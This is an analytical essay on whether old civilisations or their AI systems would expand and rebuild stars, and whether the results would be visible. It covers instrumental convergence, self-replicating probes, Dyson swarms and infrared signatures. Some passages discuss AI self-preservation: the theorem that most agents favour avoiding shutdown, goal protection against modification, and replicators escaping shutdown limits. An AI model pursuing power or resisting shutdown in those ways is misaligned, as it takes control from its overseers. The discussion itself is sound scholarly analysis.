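Philosophers have recently examined whether instrumental convergence supports as much as its defenders claim. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* distinguishes what is valuable to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many goals, but trying to become one would take too much time and probably fail. Likewise, it would be irrational for an agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible to gather resources first, because that would delay the milk.

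Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires and asks which choices it is more likely to make than chance would predict. Gallow finds biases toward leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and acting in ways that allow more choices later, but no general bias toward acquiring resources.

This result depends partly on the decisions the agent faces. Suppose it has a hundred possible plans, ninety-nine of which begin with collecting energy. If its desires are equally likely to favour each plan, there is a 99 per cent chance that it begins by collecting energy, although no single plan has an advantage. Nobody knows whether the choices of an old civilisation look like this. In a discussion of the draft, Gallow said that the part to object to is its probability distribution over desires, and asked critics which distribution they would use instead. Random desires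 are probably the wrong model for old lineages. Evolution shaped their ancestors to survive and reproduce, which makes an interest in resources more likely than it would be if desires were random, though evolution may also have given them social feelings that limit that interest.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also asks how far agents would pursue power. Even if power would help them reach their goals, they might not pursue it, or might not pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad would find money useful, for example, but would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter.

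The bank example is less of a problem for P4 than for predictions of an AI takeover, because an agent could collect the light of a lifeless system without robbing anyone. An agent with excellent morals could do this, and some might even consider it a duty if they thought that more happy lives made the universe better. But Thorstad's point about degree still applies, since most people want more money than they have but very few try to own everything.

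Thorstad also criticises a theorem published in 2021. Turner and colleagues proved that, of all the ways to shuffle an agent's rewards among the possible outcomes, at least as many favour a position with more reachable outcomes as favour one with fewer. An agent that is shut down can reach only one state, so most shuffles favour avoiding shutdown.

Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that agents will tend to go there. The natural response is that a sensible agent would see all these states as much the same. If so, we can predict little about what an agent will do from the number of states. Likewise, a billion planetary systems can be arranged in vastly more ways than one system can, but this matters only to an agent that cares about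 the differences.

A further objection is to Bostrom's reliance on the idea of "promoting" a goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* considers probability-based and fit-based accounts of promotion and finds that neither supports the conclusion that capable optimisers would be dangerous.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis against Gallow and Thorstad. Tarsney treats a position as a set of lotteries, each assigning a probability to every possible outcome. If one position offers all of another's lotteries and some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the extra lotteries extend the choice in every direction, so that the agent could make any outcome more probable than the other position allows, practically every agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose the position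 with more lotteries.

Both results require the agent to keep all its old options, and Tarsney concedes that real choices rarely allow this. We also cannot always tell which of two positions is more powerful without knowing the agent's goals. An "easy to please" agent, which likes most outcomes, mainly wants protection from the few bad ones, while a "hard to please" agent wants the power to bring about the few outcomes it likes.

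Tarsney finds the thesis most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. It predicts much less where many strong rivals make pursuing power risky. An old civilisation alone in its galaxy would be closer to the first case, since nobody there could oppose it. It might still not seek more power if its prospects at home were already very good, as they are for the satiable agent.

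The critics mostly ask whether agents would seek great power by default. Their arguments make it hard to assume that nearly every capable agent would expand, but P4 requires only that some would, so it could still be true if very few did.

### One is enough

Suppose that 1,000 civilisations have had the ability to expand, and that each independently had a 1 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that none did is

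0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about 0.004 per cent. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, adds a point about time: even if most civilisations decline, a single old one that does not could seed a large region over millions of years.

That figure assumes that the civilisations decide independently. Suppose instead that all lasting agents reason their way to the same policy, and that there is a 1 per cent chance that this policy is to expand. Then either all 1,000 civilisations expand or none does, and the chance that none does is 99 per cent. The table shows what happens when some share a policy and the rest decide independently.

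| Civilisations sharing one policy | Civilisations deciding independently | Chance that none expands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.004% |
| 900 | 100 | 36% |
| 990 | 10 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 99% |

Even a weaker connection makes a large difference. Perhaps civilisations decide separately, but some general fact about minds determines what share f of them expand, and we do not know f. If our uncertainty has the probability density 99(1 − f)⁹⁸, the average value of f is still 1 per cent, so each civilisation is as likely to expand as before. But much of the probability lies near zero, so the chance that none of the 1,000 expands is 99/1,099, or 9 per cent, which is about 2,000 times the original figure.

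So it matters a great deal whether there is a reason to expect different agents to share a policy. The orthogonality thesis is a reason to doubt that they would, because if intelligence is compatible with any final goal, clever agents will not end up with the same values just by thinking hard. Someone who believes in moral truths that every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey could reject this. Instrumental convergence does give a reason to expect a shared policy, but that policy is to acquire more resources.

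A footnote in Bostrom suggests another route to restraint. An agent that follows evidential decision theory treats its own choice as evidence about the world. It may believe that similar agents exist elsewhere and have probably made the same choice. If it would rather everyone held back than everyone raced to expand, it has a reason to hold back, even without communicating with the others. This reasoning could coordinate civilisations across a galaxy, but only those that reason this way, regard each other as similar and prefer general restraint. Agents that preferred to divide up the territory could use the same reasoning to expand peacefully.

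### Reasons for restraint

A shared policy of restraint would also need a reason that appeals to very different agents. One candidate is that growth cannot last. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, observe that exponential growth in human populations is often, perhaps always, unsustainable. On Easter Island, resource depletion probably contributed to a large fall in population. Other peoples, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari, are no less intelligent but have grown slowly. If extraterrestrials face similar limits, the survivors may be growing too slowly to have reached us. Others may have filled the Galaxy and then collapsed, leaving a "graveyard civilisation" we have not yet noticed.

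Haqq-Misra and Baum are right that exponential growth must end. If a frontier moves outward at a constant speed, the volume inside it after t years is proportional to t³, so that volume grows by a fraction 3/t each year, whatever the speed. After 300 years, territory can grow by only 1 per cent a year, and after a million years by 0.0003 per cent. But very slow growth is enough to fill a galaxy. A lineage with a head start of two billion years could go from one star to a hundred billion by doubling its number of stars once every 55 million years. Sustainability alone could explain why it had not done so only if its growth were even slower or stopped.

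A civilisation whose growth is limited can still be very large. A star gives off its light whether or not anyone collects it, so a civilisation could live on the whole output for billions of years without exhausting the star any sooner. Haqq-Misra and Baum allow that a civilisation might colonise the Galaxy quickly and then settle into slower growth, but they infer from the lack of observations that this has not happened. They may be correct, but a critic of P4 cannot use that inference as evidence about what civilisations want, because the dispute is about how to explain the lack of observations.

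Distance would make a ban on machine minds hard to enforce, but it is also a reason not to expand, because a founder could neither coordinate its colonies nor correct them if their values changed. Omohundro expected advanced AI systems to protect their goals from modification, which would limit the problem. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality does not require this, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so is not failing to pursue any goal it has. If that is right, a distant colony could come to have very different goals without being irrational. A founder that foresaw this might prefer not to have colonies.

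This would deter only founders that care what their descendants want, and even they might fear that someone else will take the territory first. Once a lineage has any colonies, drift makes further expansion more likely, because the colonies come to follow different policies and any one of them may become expansionist. Distance is no obstacle to rebuilding the home star. Light takes only about 33 minutes to cross a sphere the size of Dyson's, so one government could run it.

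Satiable goals may be the most natural reason to stop expanding. Beings who want comfort, company and interesting work might have all they need on one planet, or in a few habitats around it. But their society's total needs stay bounded only if it limits its population. If each member needs 10,000 watts, a planet's supply is enough for ten trillion of them, and a population of ten billion growing at 1 per cent a year would reach that number in about 700 years. The members also have to stay satisfied, because a small group that wanted a larger telescope, a longer calculation or more descendants would be enough to start an expansion, just as one expansionist civilisation among a thousand would be.

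The astrophysicist Sergey Popov proposed in May 2026 that AI might end large-scale expansion. As Ivliev summarises the argument, civilisations become too complex for their members to manage, so they hand more of their strategic decisions to AI. If the main motives for conquering the Galaxy are prestige and romance, a rational AI will have no reason to do it. Every civilisation that became complex enough would go through the same change, so this would be a common cause of the kind the independence calculation ignores.

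Ivliev replies that rationality is relative to goals. An AI that drops prestige projects may still want to preserve life and knowledge, study other planets or keep its options open. It might also want more computation, for reasons unrelated to prestige or romance. Popov's argument is plausible for crewed expeditions and monuments, but to rule out expansion in general, he would have to show that all motives for it are irrational. The orthogonality thesis implies that he can't, since a perfectly rational agent could want as many stars as possible.

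### Quiet expansion

In June 2026, Ivliev proposed that AI would favour expansion but keep it small. The key threshold is "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry", the stage at which a civilisation's machines can run, repair and extend an industry beyond the home planet with little biological help. After that, a civilisation could send out small probes carrying archives, genomes and manufacturing instructions as insurance against disaster at home.

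A 10-kilogram probe at 1 per cent of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of

½mv² = ½ × 10 × (3 × 10⁶)² = 4.5 × 10¹³ joules,

or 12.5 gigawatt-hours. That is about nine hours of the sunlight falling on one square kilometre at the Earth's distance from the Sun. Ivliev assumes some 10,000 target systems within 100 light-years. One probe for each would take 4.5 × 10¹⁷ joules, roughly what humanity generates in half a day, although a real programme would need more for inefficient engines and for slowing down. Launching one probe a year, a civilisation would finish in 10,000 years.

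Ivliev's case for making backups is that pV > c. Here p is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would destroy a civilisation confined to one place, V is the value the civilisation puts on surviving, and c is the value of the resources the backups would use. Since c is tiny, even a small risk should justify making them. However, the formula leaves out the chance that the backups fail and the chance that one of them becomes a danger to its makers. A cautious civilisation might think the second risk is greater than the risk of catastrophe.

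Ivliev recognises the danger of uncontrolled copying and expects the AI to limit it. Each successful probe would make only two or three others from local material, with regular audits and a way for the launching civilisation to shut any of them down. Even so, there would be between a million and a billion sites within a few million years. The limits would have to be extremely reliable, because if each of a billion sites had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of escaping them, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one did. A shutdown order would also take decades or millennia to reach that site.

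The proposal does not easily explain the silence. Ivliev argues that if an old civilisation of this kind had arisen within reach of us, it would probably have left probes in or near the solar system, and concludes that none arose within that range. This argument resembles Tipler's and has the same weakness, since small probes could have gone unnoticed.

### Wanting to spread and wanting to use everything

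Quiet expansion shows that P4 can cover two different desires: to be present in many places, and to use all the matter and energy an agent can reach. An agent may have either desire without the other.

| | Uses little of what it reaches | Uses nearly all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | A planet or a few habitats | One rebuilt star |
| Spreads | Scattered probes and archives | Many rebuilt stars, perhaps a whole galaxy |

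Only agents in the right-hand column rebuild stars. An agent that wants to compute as much as possible could enclose its own star without travelling to others. Ivliev's probes could reach every star in the Galaxy without changing how any of them shine. These probes would be hard to see even if their makers were not trying to hide, so deliberate hiding would be a separate reason for a faint trace.

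Most of the motives Ivliev lists lead to spreading without heavy use of resources. Insurance, for example, is a satiable goal. If each site has a 10 per cent chance of destruction over some period, and the disasters are independent, ten sites reduce the chance of losing everything to one in ten billion. An eleventh adds almost nothing, and no site needs a star's full output. This is roughly what Tarsney's "easy to please" agent would want. Rebuilding star after star requires a goal more like the linear or logarithmic one, for which another star always adds value.

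Competition could turn expansion that leaves most of each system unused into expansion that consumes it. The unused material is available to others, including the lineage's own descendants if they change. Those that turn local material into more copies will soon outnumber those that do not, unless the original lineage guards its territory. Guarding it might take only modest power if the lineage arrived first and could destroy rivals' small probes before they multiplied. A galaxy could then remain without unusual infrared emission because a lineage that uses little energy had claimed it.

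The distinction changes the "one is enough" calculation, because the argument needs civilisations to build as well as expand. Suppose 1,000 civilisations each have an independent 1 per cent chance of expanding. If only one expander in ten uses most of what it reaches, the chance that none of them does so is 37 per cent. If only one in a hundred does, the chance is 90 per cent. Civilisations that rebuild their own star without expanding would lower these figures, though a single enclosed star is much harder to find than a galaxy full of them.

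## Whether stars and galaxies can be rebuilt

P5 is the claim that agents who want astronomical amounts of matter and energy can get them. The difficulty depends on how much they want. Enclosing the home star takes mining and manufacturing on a huge scale. Settling the Galaxy adds voyages of hundreds or thousands of years, and settling other galaxies adds voyages of millions or billions.

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) present a plan that covers all of this. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task they can perform. Because bacteria copy themselves and brains think, these assumptions allow for self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence.

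### Taking Mercury apart

The plan encloses the Sun with material from Mercury, which has a mass of 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms. Half of that mass becomes collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun, mostly thin mirrors that focus sunlight onto heat engines. A sphere at that distance has an area of 4.2 × 10²² square metres, so there are 3.9 kilograms of material per square metre, enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

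Lifting all of Mercury against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, as much energy as the Sun gives off in 79 minutes. Nobody would have that much energy at the start, so the plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet and uses their output to build more.

1. The panels receive about 9 billion watts of sunlight and deliver a third of it as useful power.
2. A tenth of the useful power lifts material. Each kilogram needs about 9 million joules to escape, so the machines can launch some 33 kilograms a second.
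3. Half of that material becomes collectors, at a rate of about 134 square kilometres a year for every square kilometre already working.
4. Each collector starts work five years after its material leaves the ground, and its power goes back to Mercury to lift more.

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years. A simplified recalculation, which treats the energy needed per kilogram as constant, gives 33 to 36 years, so their figure is about right on their assumptions. Even if those assumptions change a lot, the time stays within a few centuries. 36 years becomes about 59 with a tenth of the lifting power, or about 240 with a delay of fifty years instead of five.

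Heat is a tighter limit than power. Nine-tenths of the useful energy is lost or goes into breaking chemical bonds and processing material. If only a ninth of that stayed in the planet as heat, it would equal the energy used for lifting. To shed that heat within the last four years, Mercury's surface would have to radiate about 190 million watts per square metre, which requires a temperature of about 7,600 K, hotter than the surface of the Sun. At 1,000 K, shedding it would take about 13,000 years.

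Armstrong and Sandberg mention cooling the core as a worry, but their timescale includes no limit on heat. Engineers could process the material in space instead, or let each load carry some heat away. Thirty-one years still looks too optimistic, but taking 13,000 years would hardly weaken P5, because that is brief compared with the life of a star.

### What exists and what does not

The plan depends much more on whether the machines can make everything they need from Mercury's rock. If just 1 per cent of the swarm's mass had to come from Earth, Earth would have to supply 1.7 × 10²¹ kilograms, more than the mass of the oceans. Replacement chips would weigh far less, but a factory that cannot make them stops growing when it runs out.

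Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, considers large self-replicating probes to be within humanity's immediate capacities. He proposes, among other things, building nuclear reactors from lunar materials, modelled on Magnox, an early British design. Many of the separate parts exist in some form.

| Part | What exists | What the full plan needs |
|---|---|---|
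| Self-copying | Bacteria and plants; a 1980 NASA design for a lunar factory | A factory that makes all its own parts from rock |
| Control | AI that does some professional work on computers | AI that runs mines and factories unattended |
| Blueprints | 5.27 megabits stored in DNA by 2012 | Records that stay readable for millions of years |
| Power | Solar panels and fission reactors | Collectors made in space; reactors that extract 90 per cent of their fuel's energy |
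| Speed | Voyager 1, at about 0.006 per cent of the speed of light | About 1 per cent for the Galaxy; 50 to 99 per cent for other galaxies |

Self-copying is the largest extrapolation in the table. A seed weighing a gram or less can build a large structure out of air, water and soil, but the chemistry involved took billions of years to evolve and would not work on bare rock in a vacuum. Human industry can work metal and silicon, but only with the support of a whole economy. Nobody has yet combined the two abilities, though no known law of physics prevents it.

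Ellery also doubts that today's language models could control such a probe, because they learn from text and have no body. This objection is weaker now that leading models can control simulated robots, though running a mine for decades without help is much harder.

### Copying errors and machine failure

A self-replicating probe also has to keep working after many rounds of copying. Axel Kowald argued in 2015 that errors would build up over generations until the probes stopped working, and that this "error catastrophe" could explain why we find none in the solar system. Ellery replies that error-correcting codes can protect the blueprint.

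The arithmetic strongly supports Ellery. Suppose the blueprint has 10¹² bits and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption per generation. A single copy would pick up about a million errors per generation. If the probe carries seven copies and takes a majority vote on every bit, an error gets through only when at least four copies are wrong in the same place, which has a probability of about 35 × (10⁻⁶)⁴ for each bit. The expected number of errors in the whole blueprint is then about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per generation. This assumes the errors are independent, so a burst of radiation that damaged all seven copies at once would be more dangerous.

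Even with a perfect blueprint, a probe can't keep copying itself accurately if its tools wear out. A slightly inaccurate lathe makes parts for a new lathe that is less accurate still, and the error grows with each generation. Ellery proposes measuring and recalibrating the tools in every generation, which works if the probe has a standard that does not drift, such as the wavelength of light from a particular atom.

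Probes can fail often without stopping the expansion, as long as they produce working copies faster than they fail. If each probe sends out two copies and each copy has a 60 per cent chance of success, a probe produces 1.2 working copies on average. A single probe's line would still die out 44 per cent of the time, but if the builders launched ten probes, the chance that every line died out would be about 0.03 per cent.

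Ellery would also limit the number of generations, as the Hayflick limit does for human cells by capping how many times they can divide. The limit would prevent runaway copying, but it might also prevent the probes from crossing the Galaxy. Tipler's thirty-seven doublings would produce enough probes for every star, but reaching those stars could take far more generations. If each generation moves ten light-years, reaching the far side of the Galaxy takes 10,000 generations. With a limit of forty, each generation would have to travel about 2,500 light-years.

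### Crossing the Galaxy

The estimate behind Hart and Tipler's claim comes from dividing the Galaxy's width by a craft's speed. At a tenth of the speed of light, a craft crosses the Galaxy's 100,000 light-years in a million years. Vidal and colleagues point out that it could have done so 4,500 times since the Earth formed. At 1 per cent of the speed of light, one crossing takes ten million years, about a thousandth of the Galaxy's age.

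Stops add to this. If a frontier crosses a distance D at speed v, in hops of length h with a pause p after each, the crossing takes

time = D/v + (D/h) × p.

Crossing the Galaxy in hops of ten light-years would involve 10,000 pauses. Robert Freitas's 1980 design for a self-replicating probe needed 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathered fuel slowly. Pauses of that length would add five million years to the ten million of travel, and pauses of 5,000 years would add fifty million. The crossing would take as long as the Galaxy has existed only if each pause lasted about a million years. In 1981 William Newman and Carl Sagan estimated that exploring the Galaxy's disk would take between 50 million and one billion years.

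Even very slow craft could have crossed the galaxy by now. At Voyager 1's speed, travelling 100,000 light-years takes about 1.8 billion years, slightly less than the typical head start of two billion years. Voyager itself, however, could not survive the trip, stop at the end or build a copy of itself.

A probe would find building material at most of its stops. Ellery cites studies showing that the small rocky bodies some white dwarfs have swallowed were mostly oxygen, magnesium, silicon and iron, like our own asteroids. He estimates that stars with at least a tenth of the Sun's share of heavy elements have enough solid matter for a probe to use.

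A frontier might still leave gaps. In some models that Ellery reviews, settlements last for a limited time and stars drift past one another, so clusters of settled systems surround regions that nobody has visited recently, and Earth could be in one of those regions. Ellery answers that these models describe populations looking for somewhere to live, whereas a probe needs only raw material and would search every system in turn. This is a good reply for probes that explore, but it is less convincing for agents that rebuild stars, because they have to stay and maintain their works, much as settlers would.

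### Reaching other galaxies

In Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario, the builders use the finished swarm to launch probes directly at every galaxy within reach, rather than travelling from star to star. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator, far lighter than Freitas's 500-tonne design. An electromagnetic launcher accelerates the probe, so it needs fuel only to stop.

Stopping is the expensive part. A rocket that has to shed a speed Δv must start with a mass m₀ that satisfies

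Δv = c × tanh[(w/c) × ln(m₀/m₁)],

where m₁ is the final mass, c is the speed of light and w is the effective speed of the exhaust. They put w at about 4 per cent of the speed of light for fission, 8 per cent for fusion and 57 per cent for antimatter. The launch times in the table are how long the swarm would take to supply the energy for every launch.

| Rocket for stopping | Cruising speed | Launch mass | Farthest reach (light-years) | Galaxies in reach | Launch time, 30 g replicator | Launch time, 500 t replicator |
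|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of light speed | 35 t | 4.0 billion | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 t | 7.6 billion | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 13.3 billion | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

A probe travelling at a given speed can reach galaxies only up to a certain distance, because the expansion of the universe carries more distant ones away too fast for the probe ever to catch them.

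Their arithmetic is mostly correct. The rocket equation gives the launch masses they state before they round them up. Multiplying the reachable volumes by the density of galaxies they use gives totals about 10 per cent below theirs, probably because they rounded their inputs. They also consider a 1-kilogram probe that has no rocket and relies on the expansion of the universe to slow it down. The kinetic energy they state for this probe is ten times too high, but their total for all the launches is correct.

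The six hours in the title measure energy and could not be a real launch schedule. To launch 1.5 billion fusion probes in six hours, the builders would have to send off 70,000 every second. A launcher that accelerated them at a million times Earth's gravity would need a barrel about six million kilometres long, sixteen times the distance to the Moon. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest pushing the probes with lasers or particle beams instead. Since the builders have no deadline, they could also use far fewer launchers over thousands of years.

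The rockets are less robust, and Armstrong and Sandberg name rocket efficiency as one of the two weakest parts of the plan. If the fission rocket were half as efficient, its launch mass would rise from 31 tonnes to about 9,600 tonnes. Critical mass is another problem, which they do not discuss. A bare sphere of uranium-235 sustains a chain reaction only above about 50 kilograms. Reflectors and moderators lower that figure, but not to a few grams. A fission rocket that burned down to 30 grams would do more than half of its slowing after its mass fell below 50 kilograms. A heavier replicator avoids the problem, but then the launch takes centuries rather than half an hour.

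Dust is the other weak point. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, a grain of 1.5 × 10⁻¹² kilograms hits with the energy of a grenade. The builders must launch about exp(dAρ) probes for one to arrive, where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the density of dangerous grains. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate 31 for the most distant galaxies and round this up to 40.

Because the formula is exponential, ten times as much dust would raise that number to nearly 10¹⁵. They conclude that reaching anything outside our local group of galaxies would then be problematic. But by their formula, a galaxy 300 million light-years away would still need only two or three probes.

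The formula also assumes a cross-section of one square centimetre. That is plausible for a probe of a few kilograms, but a 35-tonne craft made mostly of uranium would have to be about 18 kilometres long to have that cross-section. The heavier designs would need shielding, such as a disposable screen flying ahead, which Armstrong and Sandberg mention but leave out of their calculation. Dust is much less dangerous to craft travelling within the Galaxy, even though there is more of it, because at 1 per cent of the speed of light a grain has to be about 120,000 times heavier to do the same damage.

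They also argue that a probe inert enough to survive a voyage between stars could survive one between galaxies, because the voyage differs only in taking longer. But radiation damage builds up with time, and a billion-year flight would expose the probe for a million times longer than a thousand-year one. P5 is therefore well supported for the home star and the Galaxy if self-replicating industry is possible, but much less so for distant galaxies.

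If intergalactic travel works, builders from millions of galaxies could have reached us. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could have arrived by now from 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, with a start five billion years ago, they could have arrived from 388 million.

### Swarms that grind themselves to dust

A Dyson swarm needs constant attention once it exists. Its members orbit at all angles, so that together they catch light going in every direction, and orbits at different angles cross. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculated how long such a swarm would last if nobody steered it. For randomly arranged orbits, the average time before a given member is hit is roughly

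collision time ≈ orbital period / (2π × F),

where F is the covering fraction, the share of the star's light that the swarm intercepts.

A complete swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun has an orbital period of one year and F close to 1, so its members start colliding within about two months. At Mercury's distance, where Armstrong and Sandberg put theirs, collisions start within about two weeks. A swarm at the Earth's distance that covered 1 per cent of the Sun would have about 16 years before its members started colliding.

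A swarm can destroy itself even faster than this, because each collision produces fragments that cause more collisions. Lacki estimates that objects built like present satellites break up in impacts at about 0.3 kilometres a second, a hundredth of the Earth's orbital speed. In his simulations, a complete and randomly arranged swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun grinds itself down in a little over two days.

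Builders could keep the orbits from crossing by nesting the swarm in thin circular belts, each slightly larger and more tilted than the one inside it. But the planets would gradually disturb this arrangement. Under the Lidov–Kozai effect, the pull of a distant body turns a steeply tilted circular orbit into a long, narrow one with less tilt, which would then cross the other belts. Jupiter does this to objects at the Earth's distance from the Sun in about 150,000 years. By Lacki's formula, it would take about 620,000 years at Mercury's distance, and a tightly packed swarm would start colliding well before the cycle was complete.

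Active maintenance can prevent all this. The members could steer by tilting their mirrors, since reflected sunlight pushes on them. For members weighing a tonne per square metre at the Earth's distance from the Sun, Lacki calculates that sunlight can change their speed by up to 0.14 kilometres a second every thousand years. Correcting a dangerous drift takes a change of about 0.3 kilometres a second, and such drifts take tens of thousands of years to develop. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors are closer to the Sun and about 250 times lighter, so they could correct themselves much faster. The swarm would still need working control systems for as long as it lasted, and robots to replace broken members and collect the debris.

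McInnes (2026), in *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*, considers reflectors so light that the pressure of the star's light holds them up against its gravity, so they don't need to orbit. He finds that a swarm of these, called a Dyson bubble, is normally unstable but can in principle stabilise itself if it forms a dense cloud around the star. He suggests that such swarms might survive as relics without intervention.

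His model is deliberately simple, with perfectly reflecting discs. For the Sun, the reflectors can weigh at most about 1.5 grams per square metre, and Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors weigh over 2,500 times as much. Lacki (2026), in *Dust to Dust*, calls the idea elegant but warns that the balance could fail as the reflectors lost their shine or alignment.

### How long a dead civilisation's works stay visible

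Lacki's results suggest that most abandoned Dyson swarms vanish within a few million years, and dense ones possibly much sooner. If swarms instead outlasted their builders by billions of years, astronomers could hope to find those of every civilisation that had ever built one.

Structures that broke apart would leave little behind. Around a star like the Sun, the pressure of light blows the finest dust out of the system in about one orbit. Around a dim red dwarf, the fragments keep colliding until they become a thin cloud of charged atoms. Lacki suggests that a few of the escaping grains might land on the Moon, where someone could find them.

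How long a swarm lasts affects what we can infer from seeing none. Suppose that 1,000 civilisations in view each enclosed a star in a swarm at some random time in the last five billion years. If each swarm stood for a million years and then disappeared, each would have a one-in-5,000 chance of standing now, and we would have an 82 per cent chance of seeing none. If the swarms lasted forever, we would see all 1,000, except any so recent that their effects had not yet reached us. The argument is therefore much stronger against builders who are still active, or whose machines are, than against builders who died out long ago.

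The same could happen to a whole galaxy. Spreading across a galaxy is usually estimated to take a civilisation between one million and 100 million years, which Lacki notes is similar to or longer than the time its abandoned swarms would survive. If settlements died out soon after they were founded, a distant observer might only ever see a thin shell of swarms moving outward with ordinary stars behind it, never a fully enclosed galaxy. Lacki asks whether a Type III civilisation could have filled the Milky Way a billion years ago and vanished without a trace.

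One possible trace is missing planets, because builders who wanted their swarms to last would have a reason to remove any planets that disturbed them. Lacki estimates that a Type II civilisation could expel a planet like Jupiter with a few decades of its star's output. The solar system still has its giant planets, and astronomers have found more than 6,000 planets around other stars, so no civilisation of that kind can have cleared every system in our part of the Galaxy. Builders who steered their swarms around the planets, or who took only a small one like Mercury, would be much harder to rule out.

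## Whether large-scale engineering would be visible

P6 is the claim that astronomers could see this kind of engineering from far away. It rests on conservation of energy. A swarm can only store the energy it absorbs from starlight or send it out again.

A swarm of solar collectors could not keep storing all the energy it absorbs. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors would have half the mass of Mercury. If they kept all the sunlight they absorbed, each kilogram would gain about 2,300 joules a second, enough to vaporise iron within an hour. For this reason, *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright, 2023) assumes that any long-lived swarm gives off energy as fast as it collects it. A working swarm would therefore dim its star in visible light and glow in the infrared.

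### The energy balance

Wright and colleagues express this in a notation they call AGENT, after the symbols for its five quantities. Four of them are powers, each measured as a fraction of the available starlight:

- α (alpha) is the starlight that a civilisation absorbs.
- ε (epsilon) is the power it gets from other sources, such as nuclear fuel.
- γ (gamma) is the waste heat it gives off as thermal radiation.
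- ν (nu) is the energy it disposes of in any other way, such as radio beams or neutrinos.

The fifth is the temperature of the waste heat. If the civilisation is not storing energy, then

α + ε = γ + ν.

For humanity, α is about 10⁻⁷ of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, while ε and γ are both about 10⁻⁴. A complete swarm that uses only starlight has α = γ = 1.

An agent that didn't use its star's energy would still glow with waste heat. Wright and colleagues give the example of a civilisation that feeds a spinning black hole one Jupiter mass over five billion years and turns 40 per cent of that mass into energy. Its star would shine as before, but the civilisation would give off about as much waste heat as the Sun gives off light. They expect long-lived civilisations to rely mostly on starlight, because the planets have only about a thousandth of the Sun's mass. Turning the planets entirely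 into energy would yield no more than the Sun gives off over its lifetime.

A civilisation could avoid most of the glow by raising ν. It could convert starlight into a radio or laser beam, which carries a lot of energy but almost no entropy, and point the beam away from any observers. By Wright's formulas, an ideal swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun could beam away 97 per cent of the light and radiate the other 3 per cent at about 160 K. But the swarm would still block its star, and the civilisation could not use the beamed energy for thinking, because a computer turns the energy it uses into heat where it runs.

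Even a partial swarm can be noticeable. Suppose one absorbs 15 per cent of the light of a 4,000 K star and radiates at 255 K. The star's visible light falls by 15 per cent, which is easy to miss. Wright and colleagues calculate that its infrared brightness rises by nearly 7 magnitudes, or almost 600 times. Their approximation holds only at wavelengths well above 50 microns, so this figure is too high for the wavelengths at which the swarm is brightest. The full formula for thermal radiation gives an increase of about 15 times at 10 microns and 110 times at 20 microns, which is still far easier to notice than the dimming.

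The dimming of a single star also depends on our viewing angle, since a swarm concentrated in a flat belt might never pass between us and the star. In a galaxy with billions of swarms, the effect of viewing angle averages out.

### How cold a swarm can be

The energy balance Dyson used, L = 4πR²σT⁴, gives the temperature of a complete swarm at any distance R from its star. The temperature is inversely proportional to the square root of the distance. The table lists temperatures for swarms around the Sun and the number of bits a computer at each temperature could erase per joule at the Landauer limit.

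| Temperature | Distance (Earth–Sun = 1) | Area (swarm at the Earth's distance = 1) | Wavelength of strongest glow | Bits erased per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 394 K | 1 | 1 | 7 microns | 2.7 × 10²⁰ |
| 300 K | 1.7 | 3 | 10 microns | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
| 100 K | 16 | 240 | 29 microns | 1.0 × 10²¹ |
| 30 K | 170 | 30,000 | 97 microns | 3.5 × 10²¹ |
| 10 K | 1,550 | 2.4 million | 290 microns | 1.0 × 10²² |

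Wright and colleagues give about 250 K for a sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun, close to the temperature of a planet there. A closed shell has to be hotter than a planet because it can lose heat only from its outer side, while a planet can lose heat in every direction. A loose swarm's temperature would be somewhere in between.

These figures show a tension in the argument. P2 suggests that old lineages care about efficient computing. The energy needed to erase a bit falls with temperature, so an agent that wanted the most computation from each joule would keep its machines cold. Cooling from 300 K to 30 K allows ten times as many erasures per joule, but the swarm needs a hundred times the radius and ten thousand times the area. If its members weighed as much per square metre as Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors, a 30 K swarm would need about 17 Jupiter masses, and a 10 K swarm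 would need more mass than the Sun has. Using all the planets as raw material, builders could reach about 60 K, or colder with thinner members.

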